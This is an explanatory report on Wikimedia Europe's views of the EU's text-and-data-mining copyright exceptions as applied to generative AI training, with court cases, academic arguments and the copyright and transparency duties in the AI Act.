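# Wikimedia Europe on EU text-and-data-mining rules and generative AI training

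## What is Wikimedia Europe, and what do the EU's text-and-data-mining exceptions allow?

Wikimedia Europe is a non-profit association in Brussels. It represents the European organisations of the Wikimedia movement, the network of volunteers and non-profits around Wikipedia, in debates on European Union law. One debate concerns text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text, images or other data to find information such as patterns and correlations. EU copyright law has had two exceptions for mining since 2019. Lawmakers wrote them before ChatGPT existed, mostly with researchers and data analysts in mind. The exceptions have since become the main rules on whether a developer in the EU may copy other people's work to train generative AI.

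### The association

On 20 July 2022, representatives of 21 European Wikimedia affiliates committed their organisations to founding Wikimedia Europe. It gained formal recognition on 13 January 2023, according to its own page on Meta-Wiki, the Wikimedia movement's coordination site. By April 2025 it had 31 members, made up of user groups, thematic organisations and national chapters such as Wikimedia France.

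Wikimedia Europe's predecessor, the Free Knowledge Advocacy Group EU, joined the EU's register of lobbyists in January 2014, according to register data in LobbyFacts' *Wikimedia Europe*. The budget in 2022 was €217,000, including €140,000 from the German chapter, Wikimedia Deutschland, to pay for staff. By 2025 the budget had grown to €800,000, for a staff of five. That is still much less than the €18.5 million in donations and €6.9 million in contributions that Wikimedia Deutschland reports receiving that year.

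Two of the five work mainly on policy. Michele Failla advises on EU law, chiefly media regulation, fundamental rights and platform rules. The policy director covers copyright and AI, as well as child protection, disinformation and content moderation. The staff page lists the policy director as Dimi Zagorski, while Dimitrov uses the same job title in *Wikimedia Europe monitors access to free knowledge in Brussels* (2025); the two names appear to belong to one person. The breadth of this role may help explain why the association's statements on mining are short and scattered.

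Dimitrov describes the job as watching EU legislation for its effects on free knowledge and explaining to lawmakers how rules meant for large commercial platforms can hurt volunteer projects. Much of the advocacy applies what the movement calls the Wikipedia Test, under which a law is bad if it makes it harder for Wikipedia or similar non-profit projects to exist.

Wikimedia Europe is separate from the Wikimedia Foundation, the US non-profit that hosts Wikipedia. The Foundation has its own entry in the EU lobby register, which notes that European chapters may take up EU initiatives individually (LobbyFacts' *Wikimedia Foundation*). The bodies still cooperate a good deal. In a speaker profile for the movement's annual conference (Wikimania's *Michele Failla* (2025)), Failla mentions working closely with the Foundation's policy team and with the Italian, French and German chapters. But a Foundation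 statement on AI is evidence only of the Foundation's view, since chapters can take their own positions.

The same caution applies to COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and for users' rights in copyright. Wikimedia Europe is a member, and COMMUNIA's *Dimitar Dimitrov* profile lists Wikimedia's lead EU advocate as the association's vice-president. The two organisations probably agree on most things, but a COMMUNIA paper is not by itself a statement of Wikimedia Europe's position.

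### Where its views appear

Wikimedia Europe does not appear to have published a stand-alone position paper on text and data mining and AI training, so readers have to piece together its view from its blog, consultation replies, joint statements, press remarks and monthly monitoring report on EU policy.

These do not all carry the same weight. When the association signs a joint statement, as it did in October 2023, it publicly commits itself to the wording. But joint texts tend to be compromises, and readers cannot tell from a signature which sentences a signatory cared about and which it merely tolerated.

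The monitoring reports are better evidence of what the association thinks in its own words, but they are also the most casual source. The policy director prepares them for a public mailing list whose subscribers include EU institutions, journalists and some of the association's opponents, but a subject rarely gets more than a few lines. In its January report, Wikimedia Europe (2026) covered a European Parliament text on copyright and generative AI in five sentences, called it "a bit of a potpourri" and referred readers to COMMUNIA for the detail. A press remark is weaker evidence still, because it is one employee's answer in a quotation that a journalist selected.

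In mid-2025 the association was still describing its work on copyright, attribution and the use of Wikimedia content for AI training as "loose threads" that it hoped to pull into a coherent strategy that year, so it would be a mistake to read any single statement as settled policy.

The subject matters to Wikimedia because its volunteers write from sources that are mostly under copyright, while AI developers train models on the volunteers' freely licensed text. Both concerns appear in an undated monitoring report, where Wikimedia Europe stresses "the ability to trace sources" and calls itself "traditionally very sceptical of extending intellectual property rights".

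### Why training involves copying

To train a model, developers use a crawler to download pages or pictures and software to clean them. They usually copy the content into a dataset, format it, and process it during training and testing (Verfassungsblog, 2025). They may make new copies at several of these points, even if no human ever looks at them.

Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive gives authors the exclusive right to authorise or prohibit reproduction of their work, whether "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent". Even a copy of a photograph stored on a server for an hour is in principle a reproduction. An older exception covers some temporary technical copies, but a dataset that a developer keeps for months is unlikely to qualify. The United States has a general fair-use defence that courts can apply to new technologies, but in the EU a developer without permission has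 to find a specific exception that covers the copying.

The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, accepts this reading. Its *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025) concludes that mining protected content usually amounts to reproducing a work, so the miner needs either the rightsholder's authorisation or an exception. The paper adds that lawmakers could have chosen differently when they brought even fleeting technical copies under copyright, as they did for software in 1991, and that some of its signatories still contest the choice.

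In the later *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice likewise considers that training language models on protected works involves acts of reproduction (Szpunar, 2026). His opinion does not bind the judges. He also regarded the training questions as hypothetical in the case before him, a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google, and warned that some of his views on such questions were provisional.

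Copyright does not protect mere facts and data, so anyone may mine them. But a machine usually has to copy a whole article to extract its facts, and copyright may restrict that copying.

### The two exceptions

The EU's rules on text and data mining are in *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market or CDSM Directive. It requires member states to write the exceptions into national law. Its numbered articles contain the rules, and the recitals before them explain the lawmakers' reasons and help courts interpret the articles.

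Article 2(2) defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, including but not limited to patterns, trends and correlations. The definition describes what the technique does and doesn't mention who uses it or whether they make money from it. Scholars disagree about whether training a generative model fits this definition.

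Only research organisations and cultural heritage institutions can use Article 3, and only for scientific research. A research organisation is a university, institute or similar body whose primary goal is research, or teaching that includes research. It must be not-for-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or pursue a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. A body does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. Heritage institutions are publicly accessible libraries and museums, archives, and film or audio heritage institutions. A Wikipedia volunteer working alone at home would not normally qualify as either type of organisation.

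These institutions may copy works to which they have "lawful access". Recital 14 defines this broadly to include works that are open access, covered by a subscription or freely available online. The exception does not grant access, so institutions cannot use it to get past a paywall. Szkalej (2025), in *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining*, argues that the lawful access requirement can restrict research and may even make the exception unworkable.

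When the research exception applies, rightsholders cannot opt out, and under Article 7(1) they cannot enforce a contract term that contradicts it. They may take measures to protect the security and integrity of their networks and databases, but only those necessary for that purpose. The research institution must store its copies securely and may keep them for research, including to let others verify the results. A university can work with a private partner and use that partner's tools.

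Article 4 allows anyone, including a university, to mine for any purpose, commercial or not. Unlike Article 3, it also covers computer programs. The material must again be lawfully accessible, and recital 18 confirms that this includes works on the open web. Miners may keep copies only as long as the mining requires. Article 7(1) does not mention Article 4, so a contract that forbids mining can bind a company even though it could not bind a university laboratory.

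Neither exception gives a miner the right to publish what it has copied. Both articles permit copying and extraction, but releasing a dataset of protected works is a separate act that needs its own justification, according to Quintais (2025) in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, a policy brief from a project that Meta and Google supported.

The exceptions do not provide for payment either. Under Recital 17, member states should not compensate rightsholders for uses under the mining "exceptions", in the plural, because only research bodies benefit and the harm would therefore be minimal. That reasoning fits Article 3, but it is hard to see how it fits Article 4, under which any company in the world can benefit and the rightsholder's protection is the opt-out.

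### How an opt-out works

Article 4 applies only if the rightsholder has not expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner". On the open web, the reservation must be machine-readable so that a crawler can detect it without a human reading the page. Elsewhere, a contract or a unilateral declaration can be enough. A photographer who does nothing therefore leaves their work open to mining. If they reserve the use, Article 4 no longer applies, and copying needs permission under the ordinary rule.

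What counts as machine-readable is not entirely clear. Recital 18 includes metadata and "terms and conditions of a website", which are usually written in ordinary prose. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes how national courts have disagreed on the question. In 2024 the Amsterdam District Court required a reservation that automated systems can in practice detect and process. In October 2025 a Danish court accepted a prohibition in a policy text that anyone could open on the website. Neither case concerned AI training.

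The European Copyright Society says the rules also leave it unclear whether an opt-out has any effect on mining that has already happened, and whether a reservation should be attached to the source where the work is stored or to the individual work.

### A laboratory, a company and a photography website

Suppose a website shows 100,000 photographs that anyone can view for free. The site's owner holds the rights and has clearly reserved them in machine-readable form in the site's code. A university laboratory wants to copy all the photographs to study how portrait lighting has changed over the decades, and a company wants them for a commercial image-recognition product.

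The laboratory may go ahead because it is a research organisation with a research purpose, and it has lawful access because the site is open to the public. The reservation does not affect Article 3, and a clause against scraping in the site's terms would be unenforceable against the laboratory. The owner may slow the laboratory's crawler if the downloads threaten to crash the server. The laboratory must store the copies securely and cannot put them online as its own gallery.

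The company cannot rely on Article 3, and the reservation means it cannot rely on Article 4 either. To use the pictures, it must negotiate a licence at whatever price the owner will accept.

Without the reservation, nothing changes for the laboratory, but the company may copy all 100,000 photographs without asking or paying, as long as no contract with the owner forbids it and the company deletes the copies once they are no longer needed for the mining. Opting out therefore gives the owner a permission to sell to the company, but not to the laboratory.

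The example gets harder if the laboratory and the company are connected, as a German case shows. LAION, a non-profit association for AI research, built a public dataset of more than 5.85 billion image-text pairs for training generative AI. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, LAION downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency whose website prohibited automated downloading, and Kneschke sued.

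In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled for LAION. According to the law firm Freshfields, the court held that the research exception and the general exception both covered the copying, and that the general one applied because the opt-out was not machine-readable. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* explains that the opt-out was a clause in natural language.

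After the first-instance ruling, which also favoured LAION, the European Copyright Society had already raised the concern that commercial developers might use datasets from research bodies to escape the stricter conditions of Article 4. It also noted that LAION's dataset held only links to the pictures. A company that wants to train on them would therefore have to download its own copies, which would require it to rely on Article 4 or get a licence. The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

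## Does Wikimedia Europe think the exceptions cover generative AI training?

Wikimedia Europe appears to think so, judging by its published remarks. It signed a statement saying so in October 2023 and said the same in its own words in January 2026. Between those dates, it mentioned problems with the opt-out in its monitoring reports and described the exceptions as still being tested. None of these texts contains a legal argument for its view, so most of the arguments on either side come from scholars, courts and other campaigners.

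### From October 2023 to January 2026

Before a round of talks on the final text of the AI Act on 24 October 2023, Wikimedia Europe issued a joint statement with COMMUNIA and Creative Commons, the non-profit that publishes the licences Wikipedia uses. The statement, published as COMMUNIA's *Statement on Transparency in the AI Act* (2023), is mostly about transparency of training data. In a short passage on copyright, the signatories wrote that lawmakers must uphold the two mining exceptions, which "provide a suitable framework for AI training".

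Their two reasons were that the exceptions offer legal certainty and strike the right balance between rightsholders' interests and the freedoms that research, creativity and innovation need. These are mainly reasons for keeping the rules. The signatories assumed that training counts as mining, eleven months before the first German ruling on the exceptions and AI datasets.

In its own introduction to the joint statement, COMMUNIA wrote that for the approach to work in practice, people need enough transparency about training data to see whether developers respect opt-outs. Wikimedia Europe did not sign that introduction, although the joint statement also supports more transparency in general.

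In the association's December 2024 monitoring report, Dimi and Michele (2024) wrote that the opt-out "doesn't always seem to work smoothly", without saying for whom. They also mentioned that the French tech lobby wanted to replace the opt-out with extended licensing, which typically lets a collecting society license works even for authors who never joined it. They took no position on the idea.

In March 2025 Dimi and Michele wrote that the exceptions "are being tested in real life", and compared this with the open question of how far fair use goes in the United States. This is more cautious than the "legal certainty" of 2023, but it is not a change of position.

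Wikimedia Europe made its clearest remark on this in January 2026, after the European Parliament's legal affairs committee had adopted a non-binding report on copyright and generative AI. It was lukewarm about much of the report, but told its subscribers that, "on the plus side", the committee recognised that the mining exceptions cover AI training. This strongly suggests that Wikimedia Europe reads the law the same way.

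### The study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee

The same committee had commissioned a study that reached the opposite conclusion. In *Generative AI and Copyright*, Lucchi (2025) argues that lawmakers did not design the exceptions for generative AI, that training exceeds their scope and that the opt-out fails in practice. The European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* lists the study among the documents it is based on.

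Lucchi argues that the mining exception should not cover generative AI training, because the law defines mining as an "analytical technique". A researcher who scans a thousand medical articles for links between drugs and side effects is extracting knowledge, whereas a model trained on the same articles to produce text in their style also encodes their syntax, tone and structure, which copyright protects. Lucchi also points out that the Court of Justice interprets exceptions strictly, and argues that a broad reading would turn Article 4 into something close to a compulsory licence, which lawmakers had deliberately avoided.

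This is a serious argument, but the definition is wider than Lucchi suggests. Where the study calls it narrow, Lucchi quotes it only up to "generate information" and omits the open-ended list of patterns, trends and correlations that follows. A model's parameters are arguably information of that kind, since they record statistical regularities in the training text. Lucchi also relies heavily on what models produce after training, but one can think an output infringes copyright without thinking the training did.

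Lucchi then applies the three-step test, a rule of international and EU law that limits all copyright exceptions. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder's legitimate interests. Lucchi thinks training fails all three steps because it is now routine industry practice, its outputs can replace works that people would otherwise have paid for, and developers take works on a huge scale without payment and often without disclosure.

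The practical complaints about the opt-out are harder to answer. There is no harmonised standard for opting out, and no tagging protocol can reliably track duplicates of a work across the web. Many small creators lack the technical knowledge to reserve their rights. Lucchi adds that a duty to opt out may conflict with the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which forbids making copyright depend on formalities. The study therefore explores a system in which developers must ask permission first.

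If all of these complaints are right, the opt-out is a poor safeguard, but training could still count as mining. Wikimedia Europe could accept most of them and still hold that Article 4 applies, though it could not easily maintain the 2023 claim that the exceptions already strike the right balance.

Lucchi concedes that some ambiguity remains. Some member states and scholars think the plain text of Article 4 may allow commercial training if the developer had lawful access and found no valid opt-out. In a Council questionnaire that the study cites, most member states considered the EU framework generally sufficient, but a majority wanted more clarity on practical points.

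The usual reply to Lucchi's argument about scope relies on the AI Act, adopted in 2024. Since August 2025, the Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the CDSM Directive. That duty would make little sense if Article 4 had nothing to do with training. Lucchi answers that transparency duties do not authorise anything and that the AI Act cannot validate past infringements. Both points are true, but the reply uses the Act only as evidence of how lawmakers understood the directive five years after adopting it. That evidence is good but not conclusive, because the Act did not change the definition of text and data mining.

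### What the German courts have decided

The Hamburg dispute between the photographer Robert Kneschke and LAION gives Wikimedia Europe's view limited support. The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception. It also leaned towards accepting that a clause in ordinary language could be machine-readable. In December 2025, the appeal court disagreed about the clause and also applied the general exception.

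LAION had downloaded Kneschke's picture to check whether it matched its caption while building a dataset, and did not train a model on it. Critics of the first ruling, whom Lucchi cites, therefore argue that permission to compile a dataset does not extend to training a model on it afterwards.

GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce from simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA. It found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that lyrics fixed in a model's parameters count as a reproduction. The court accepted that the mining exception can cover copies made to prepare a training dataset, but held that it does not cover memorised works in the finished model, because those copies do not serve analysis. OpenAI could still appeal.

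On this reasoning, a developer can comply with Article 4 when collecting data and still infringe copyright with the resulting model. Wikimedia Europe's short remarks do not distinguish between these stages. The claim that training is covered may be right about collecting data but wrong about a model that can reproduce song lyrics.

### The Advocate General's opinion in Like Company v Google

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice began when Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of several websites, sued Google in Budapest. It alleged that Google had trained the models behind its Gemini chatbot on the publisher's articles and had reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. The Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two on training and two on the answers.

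Szpunar advises the Court to reject the two training questions as inadmissible because they are hypothetical. Nothing supports the assumption that Google used Like Company's articles to train Gemini. Like Company also relies on the wrong kind of right for a complaint about training. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company claims no copyright in the articles, only the separate right that the CDSM Directive gives press publishers over the "online use" of their publications. Szpunar does not regard training as an online use, so the answer would be the same even with proof that Google had trained on the articles.

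The Advocate General discusses training anyway, for the sake of completeness. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers that the mining exception generally permits the free use of protected works for training. He bases this on the wording, context and purpose of Article 4, and finds that the three-step test does not require a different reading. In his view, training is a special case, does not conflict with normal exploitation and does not unreasonably prejudice rightsholders. Lucchi disagrees with him on all three steps.

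Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EuGH-Gutachten* that the permission does not allow developers to take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or to circumvent technical protection. Developers must also respect opt-outs. Szpunar says a common way to opt out is robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may visit on a website. He would also accept a reservation in a site's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. His position is more generous to rightsholders than the appeal ruling in Hamburg, at least for works that developers copy today.

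Whether an opt-out protects anyone also depends on bargaining power. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counts 34 premises about markets in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central premise is that publishers can bargain, but Schrepel says no competition authority has found this. If Schrepel is right, a publisher may have a legal right to refuse but too little bargaining power to use it. This would weaken the argument that the opt-out keeps the system fair, but would not change the meaning of "text and data mining".

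Szpunar suggests the Court focus on retrieval, where a chatbot fetches an article when it answers. He thinks this can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot gets past a paywall or a block on scraping, or if its answer follows the article's expression so closely that the user no longer needs the original. Anyone can still repeat the facts in an article.

According to Rijo, Like Company's own example does not appear to meet that test. A user had asked Gemini to summarise an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The answer described a 25-metre pool and public criticism of the project, neither of which was in the article.

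The opinion is the best authority so far for the view of training that Wikimedia Europe has held since 2023, but the judges are free to depart from it. They could also decide the case without discussing training if they agree that the questions are inadmissible. The Court has not yet given judgment, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation since 3 November 2026.

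### Why public developers avoid the research exception

Developers have to choose a legal basis for training before the courts have settled whether the exceptions cover it. According to COMMUNIA's *New study*, Wikimedia Europe commissioned the Polish foundation Centrum Cyfrowe and the think tank Open Future to find out how open-source projects make that choice. The findings and recommendations are the researchers' own, not Wikimedia Europe's.

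For *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*, Drabczyk and Tarkowski (2026) conducted eight in-depth interviews with technical leads, principal investigators, and legal or data experts. They deliberately chose the interviewees from six language-model projects and a repository of climate publications. This kind of sample can show what worries developers but not how common each worry is. Drabczyk and Tarkowski also openly say they want evidence to defend and strengthen the research exception.

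| Project | Basis for using protected web text | Explanation in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM, European consortium | Article 3 | Aims to leave out opted-out data anyway |
| GAMS, Slovenia | Article 3 | Also has agreements with publishers and the national library |
| Climate repository | Article 3 | Respects opt-outs to protect its reputation |
| PLLUM, Poland | Article 4 | Wanted businesses to be able to use the model |
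| SOOFI, Germany | Article 4, after starting with Article 3 | Doubted that Article 3 allows a model open to commercial use |
| Pleias, France | Neither | Trains only on openly licensed text |
| GPT-NL, Netherlands | Neither | Uses public-domain and licensed text |

Teams move to Article 4 mainly because of how their models may be used after release. Public funders often require teams to release their models openly, and anyone, including a company, can then use them commercially. Several teams fear that this takes the work outside "scientific research", even if every partner is a university. One interviewee said that being a scientific institution was not enough "because purpose matters".

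Reputation is another reason some teams respect opt-outs even though they could probably rely on Article 3, since the law is untested and the public debate is heated. The climate repository's team worried that someone might later decide it did not qualify, and it would have to re-evaluate everything.

Drabczyk and Tarkowski are inconsistent about how many projects have moved to Article 4. They write in one passage that all but one of the projects using the exceptions have chosen it, but in their project descriptions only PLLUM and SOOFI clearly do so. OpenEuroLLM and the climate repository rely on Article 3 but follow opt-outs voluntarily. It is safer to conclude that most of these teams act as if the stricter rule applied to them, whatever legal basis they name.

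One interviewee said that filtering out opt-outs written in ordinary text would take up a significant part of the project's computing budget. Teams relying on Article 4 must delete their copies when the mining ends, which makes it harder to check or improve a model later. Another project, HPLT, spent €6 million cleaning web data in 200 languages, and its developers do not know whether they may share the result. Some teams also worry about memorisation, the problem in the GEMA case, and one interviewee knew of no way to train a model to memorise less.

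Even a free licence can keep text out of training data. The GPT-NL team left out Wikipedia because its licence requires people who adapt the text to share the result on the same terms, and the team could not tell whether this would apply to a model. The team assumed that nobody would object to the use of Wikipedia, but leaving it out made the training data considerably worse.

Drabczyk and Tarkowski recommend that EU law explicitly confirm that both exceptions cover AI training, and that research institutions can still rely on Article 3 if they release a model openly. They agree with the 2023 statement about what the law should allow. But if universities with their own lawyers are unsure which exception they can use, the statement's signatories were too optimistic about how clear the law is.

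### Who can opt out?

Under Article 4(3), the works' "rightholders" make the reservation, but whoever runs the website usually controls robots.txt, and these are often different people. In an article on the opt-out, Lazarova and Luth discuss whether someone who hosts other people's works can opt out on their behalf.

A strict reading would require the author, or someone the author has authorised, to make the reservation. That would protect contributors who want developers to use their work, but would leave others with no practical way to object on a site they do not control. If the host could decide alone, a platform could close off thousands of works in which it owns no rights, and perhaps sell access to them. Crawlers would have difficulty telling whether the host owns the rights, since a robots.txt file need not identify who owns the pages. Drabczyk and Tarkowski's interviewees had already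 come across sites where the file contradicted the terms on individual documents.

The question matters for Wikipedia because volunteers keep the copyright in what they write and license it freely, while the Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers. On a strict reading, hosting the site would not by itself allow the Foundation to reserve mining rights in the volunteers' text.

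## How did the exceptions enter the AI Act, and what did Wikimedia Europe ask for?

Copyright entered the AI Act in 2023, two years after the European Commission proposed the law. The European Parliament wanted developers of generative AI to disclose their use of copyrighted training data. Negotiators kept a version of that duty and also required developers to respect opt-outs under Article 4 of the CDSM Directive. Wikimedia Europe's known contribution was signing the joint statement of October 2023. The final text matches most of what the signatories asked for, but there is no evidence that their statement caused this.

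### A late addition to a product-safety law

The AI Act works largely like a product-safety law. It sets conditions for selling AI systems in the EU, and the conditions get stricter as the use gets riskier. For example, Wikimedia Europe's February 2024 monitoring report said that a system that adds funny backgrounds to videos has lighter obligations than one that handles school admissions. Copyright in training data has no obvious place in such a law, and the Commission wrote its proposal in April 2021, well before ChatGPT was released.

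The Council, which represents national governments, settled its position in December 2022. Parliament was still working on its own version when generative AI became a political issue, and its negotiators then added Article 28b on generative models, which Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act* describes. Under the version Parliament adopted in June 2023, developers would have to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data, according to Creative Commons' *European Parliament Gives Green Light to AI Act* (2023).

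The addition was meant to address a weakness in the opt-out. Illustrators can hardly make an informed choice about opting out without knowing whether developers use their pictures, and in 2023 they could usually find out only if a developer chose to publish its dataset. When datasets were public, creators did opt out. By late April 2023, they had used a tool from the company Spawning to remove more than a billion artworks from the training set of the image generator Stable Diffusion, by Spawning's count.

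The Kluwer post supported more transparency but argued that nobody could comply with Parliament's wording if it meant an itemised list. Copyright arises without registration, the threshold of originality is low, ownership can differ between countries, and ownership data is poor. A developer with a billion scraped pages therefore cannot tell which passages are protected or who owns the rights. The post also pointed out that the wording was added late and without an impact assessment.

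Parliament and Council met on 24 October 2023 and made progress on foundation models, then the term for large models such as those behind ChatGPT. They left the remaining issues for 6 December, according to Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*. That meeting led to a provisional deal after 38 hours of talks.

### What Article 53 requires

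*Article 53* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, sets out the two copyright duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 53(1)(c), a provider must have a policy to comply with EU copyright law and, in particular, to identify and respect opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technology where necessary. Under Article 53(1)(d), the provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", following a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules.

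The European Commission's *Recital 105* shows how lawmakers connected AI development to the mining exceptions. It notes that developers may make extensive use of mining techniques to retrieve and analyse content for their models, then restates the opt-out rule. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *A first look at the copyright relevant parts* predicted that the reference to Article 4 would end the argument over whether the exception covers training, but Lucchi's study for Parliament shows that the argument continues.

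Under *Recital 106* of the AI Act, any provider that places a model on the EU market should have the copyright policy, wherever the copying for training took place. Lawmakers wanted to stop providers from gaining an advantage in the EU by training under laxer rules elsewhere. Suppose a company trains a model in California on pages whose owners have opted out, and an American court would call this fair use. Under the recital, the company should still have respected the opt-outs if it wants to offer the model in the EU.

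This is awkward because copyright is territorial. EU copyright law normally governs copying in the EU, so the company in California may not have infringed it. According to the Kluwer post on the final deal, the provision could be read as an attempt to widen the reach of copyright through a recital in a different law. The post still described the provision as necessary, since training can happen far from where people use the model, but raised doubts about whether it would be legally feasible or effective. Quintais points out that the recital refers explicitly to the policy duty, and especially to opt-outs. Article 53 does not mention where training takes place, and a recital can guide how an article is read but cannot create a duty by itself. A provider with enough at stake to challenge the claim would have a decent case.

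The Act's duties are also separate from copyright law. Under the European Commission's *Recital 108*, the AI Office should check whether a provider has fulfilled the two duties but not review the training data work by work, and the Act does not change how copyright is enforced. If a developer ignored a photographer's opt-out, the photographer would still have to sue for infringement in a national court. A developer with an exemplary policy can still lose a copyright case, for instance because its model has memorised song lyrics.

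### The October 2023 demands and the final text

Wikimedia Europe probably did not write much of the joint statement. According to *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (Creative Commons, 2023), Creative Commons and COMMUNIA worked out the positions and others signed. COMMUNIA describes it as a joint statement with Creative Commons and Wikimedia Europe. Wikimedia Europe's own monitoring report for that month (Dimi and Michele, 2023) does not mention the statement, and includes the AI Act only in a list of four laws on liability for software.

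Besides defending the mining exceptions, the statement made five points about transparency.

| Demand in October 2023 | Final AI Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency about all training data, not only copyrighted works | The summary covers all content used for training | Met |
| Lighter duties for small, non-commercial and open-source developers | Open-source providers get some relief, but not from the copyright duties | Partly met |
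| Disclosure of copyright policies | Providers must have a policy, with no express duty to publish it | Mostly unmet |
| No list of every item in the training data | A general summary is enough | Met |
| An independent body, such as the AI Office, to work out the process | The AI Office provides the template and monitors compliance | Mostly met |

The change from copyrighted works to all content made the duty easier to fulfil, because developers no longer have to sort protected material from the rest. A recital from the last weeks of negotiations also allowed them to list their main data collections and describe other sources in narrative form. According to the Kluwer post on the final deal, this largely removed the worry about excessive detail.

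The AI Act gave open-source developers a narrower exemption than the statement suggests they needed. Article 53(2) frees them from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models, provided they publish the model's parameters and let anyone use, change and share the model. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models. Open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and Article 53 has no separate exemption for non-commercial providers. Creative Commons had argued in June 2023 that merely putting an open-source model in a repository should not trigger the Act's requirements.

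The statement welcomed a proposal to make developers disclose their copyright policies, but the final article requires a provider only to "put in place" a policy. Outsiders can learn something about a provider's crawling from the training-data summary, but the summary does not replace the policy. The AI Office is also less independent than the statement called for, because it is part of the Commission.

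Some of the signatories' demands succeeded, but it is unclear how much their statement contributed. It described the AI Office as already "foreseen" and encouraged an approach that the Spanish government, then chairing the Council, was already considering. The timing of the recital on narrative summaries suggests the statement may have had some influence there, but many other groups were lobbying on the same clause.

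Wikimedia Europe did not claim credit either. In February 2024 it told subscribers that providers would have to summarise the copyrighted material used in training, including freely licensed content. It added "Don't ask how this got in there" and told them to be happy that copyright came up nowhere else. It had mistakenly limited the summary to copyrighted material, as Parliament's older version did, and overlooked the duty to respect opt-outs, which matters more for the mining exceptions. If it had lobbied hard on these clauses, it would probably have described them correctly.

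### Why creators' organisations wanted full records

On 23 November 2023, some fifteen European organisations of journalists, literary translators, scriptwriters and songwriters demanded nearly the opposite. Mangin reports in *AI Act, fifteen creative industry organisations want stricter provisions on system transparency* that they wanted those who deploy AI to prove that its training had complied with copyright, data protection and other law. They also wanted strong duties to keep records and disclose the use of copyrighted content. Without these, they argued, the protections in the CDSM Directive and EU data protection law would not have "the slightest chance to work".

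Their argument is good, because a translator who suspects that a developer has copied a novel despite an opt-out needs evidence, and the developer has nearly all of it. But the October statement had already argued that a complete list was neither practical nor necessary for implementing opt-outs or assessing compliance with the general mining exception.

The statement seems right that a complete list is impractical, for the reasons in the first Kluwer post. It also seems right about implementing opt-outs, since a crawler can obey an opt-out without anyone publishing a list. It is much less convincing about assessing compliance. A general description of sources may show whether a developer used a notorious pirate library, but it will rarely show whether the developer copied a particular novel from a particular website after its owner had opted out.

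Developers could meet the organisations' demand for proof and records without publishing a list of every work. They could keep detailed logs and show them to a regulator or court, or answer questions from individual authors. The Act requires neither for copyright purposes.

### The summary template

The Commission published its template for the summaries on 24 July 2025. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) explains that a summary should describe the public and private datasets used and list all large public ones. For scraped content, the provider should name its crawlers, give the collection period, describe the type of content and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

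A big developer that scraped a million domains would list 100,000 of them in its public summary, while a small company that did the same would list only 1,000. This partly provides the lighter treatment that the October statement requested for smaller developers. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) confirms that open-source providers must also publish a summary.

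A poet whose website falls below the cut-off cannot tell from the list whether the developer copied it. Even if the site is listed, the poet cannot tell which poems the developer took. The Commission recommends that providers give rightsholders more information about specific domains on request, but this is voluntary. It has also promised to explore "complementary mechanisms" to help rightsholders get the information they need to license and enforce their rights, which comes close to admitting that the summary alone may not be enough.

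Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, is more sympathetic to the cut-off in *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025), arguing that for many small sites, negotiating a licence may cost more than the licence is worth. It also notes that the template covers data from every stage of training, including synthetic data, whether or not anyone has rights in it. The duties do not cover articles that a chatbot retrieves after training, and Szpunar considers that retrieval the relevant part of the Like Company case.

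### The call for ISBNs

In spring 2025, before the template existed, Italy, Spain and Portugal urged the Commission to require unique identifiers in the summaries, such as ISBNs for books. They said this would help track and limit the use of protected works. In a monitoring report that May, Dimi (2025) described the Act's existing duty as vague but did not clearly support or oppose the proposal.

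According to the report, the association had an interest in traceable sources but was sceptical of longer or stronger intellectual property rights, and of "related requirements that make sharing knowledge harder". Another concern in the report was that AI models invent citations, including ISBNs. This has little to do with the proposal, because a developer would take the identifiers in a summary from its own records rather than from a chatbot's output.

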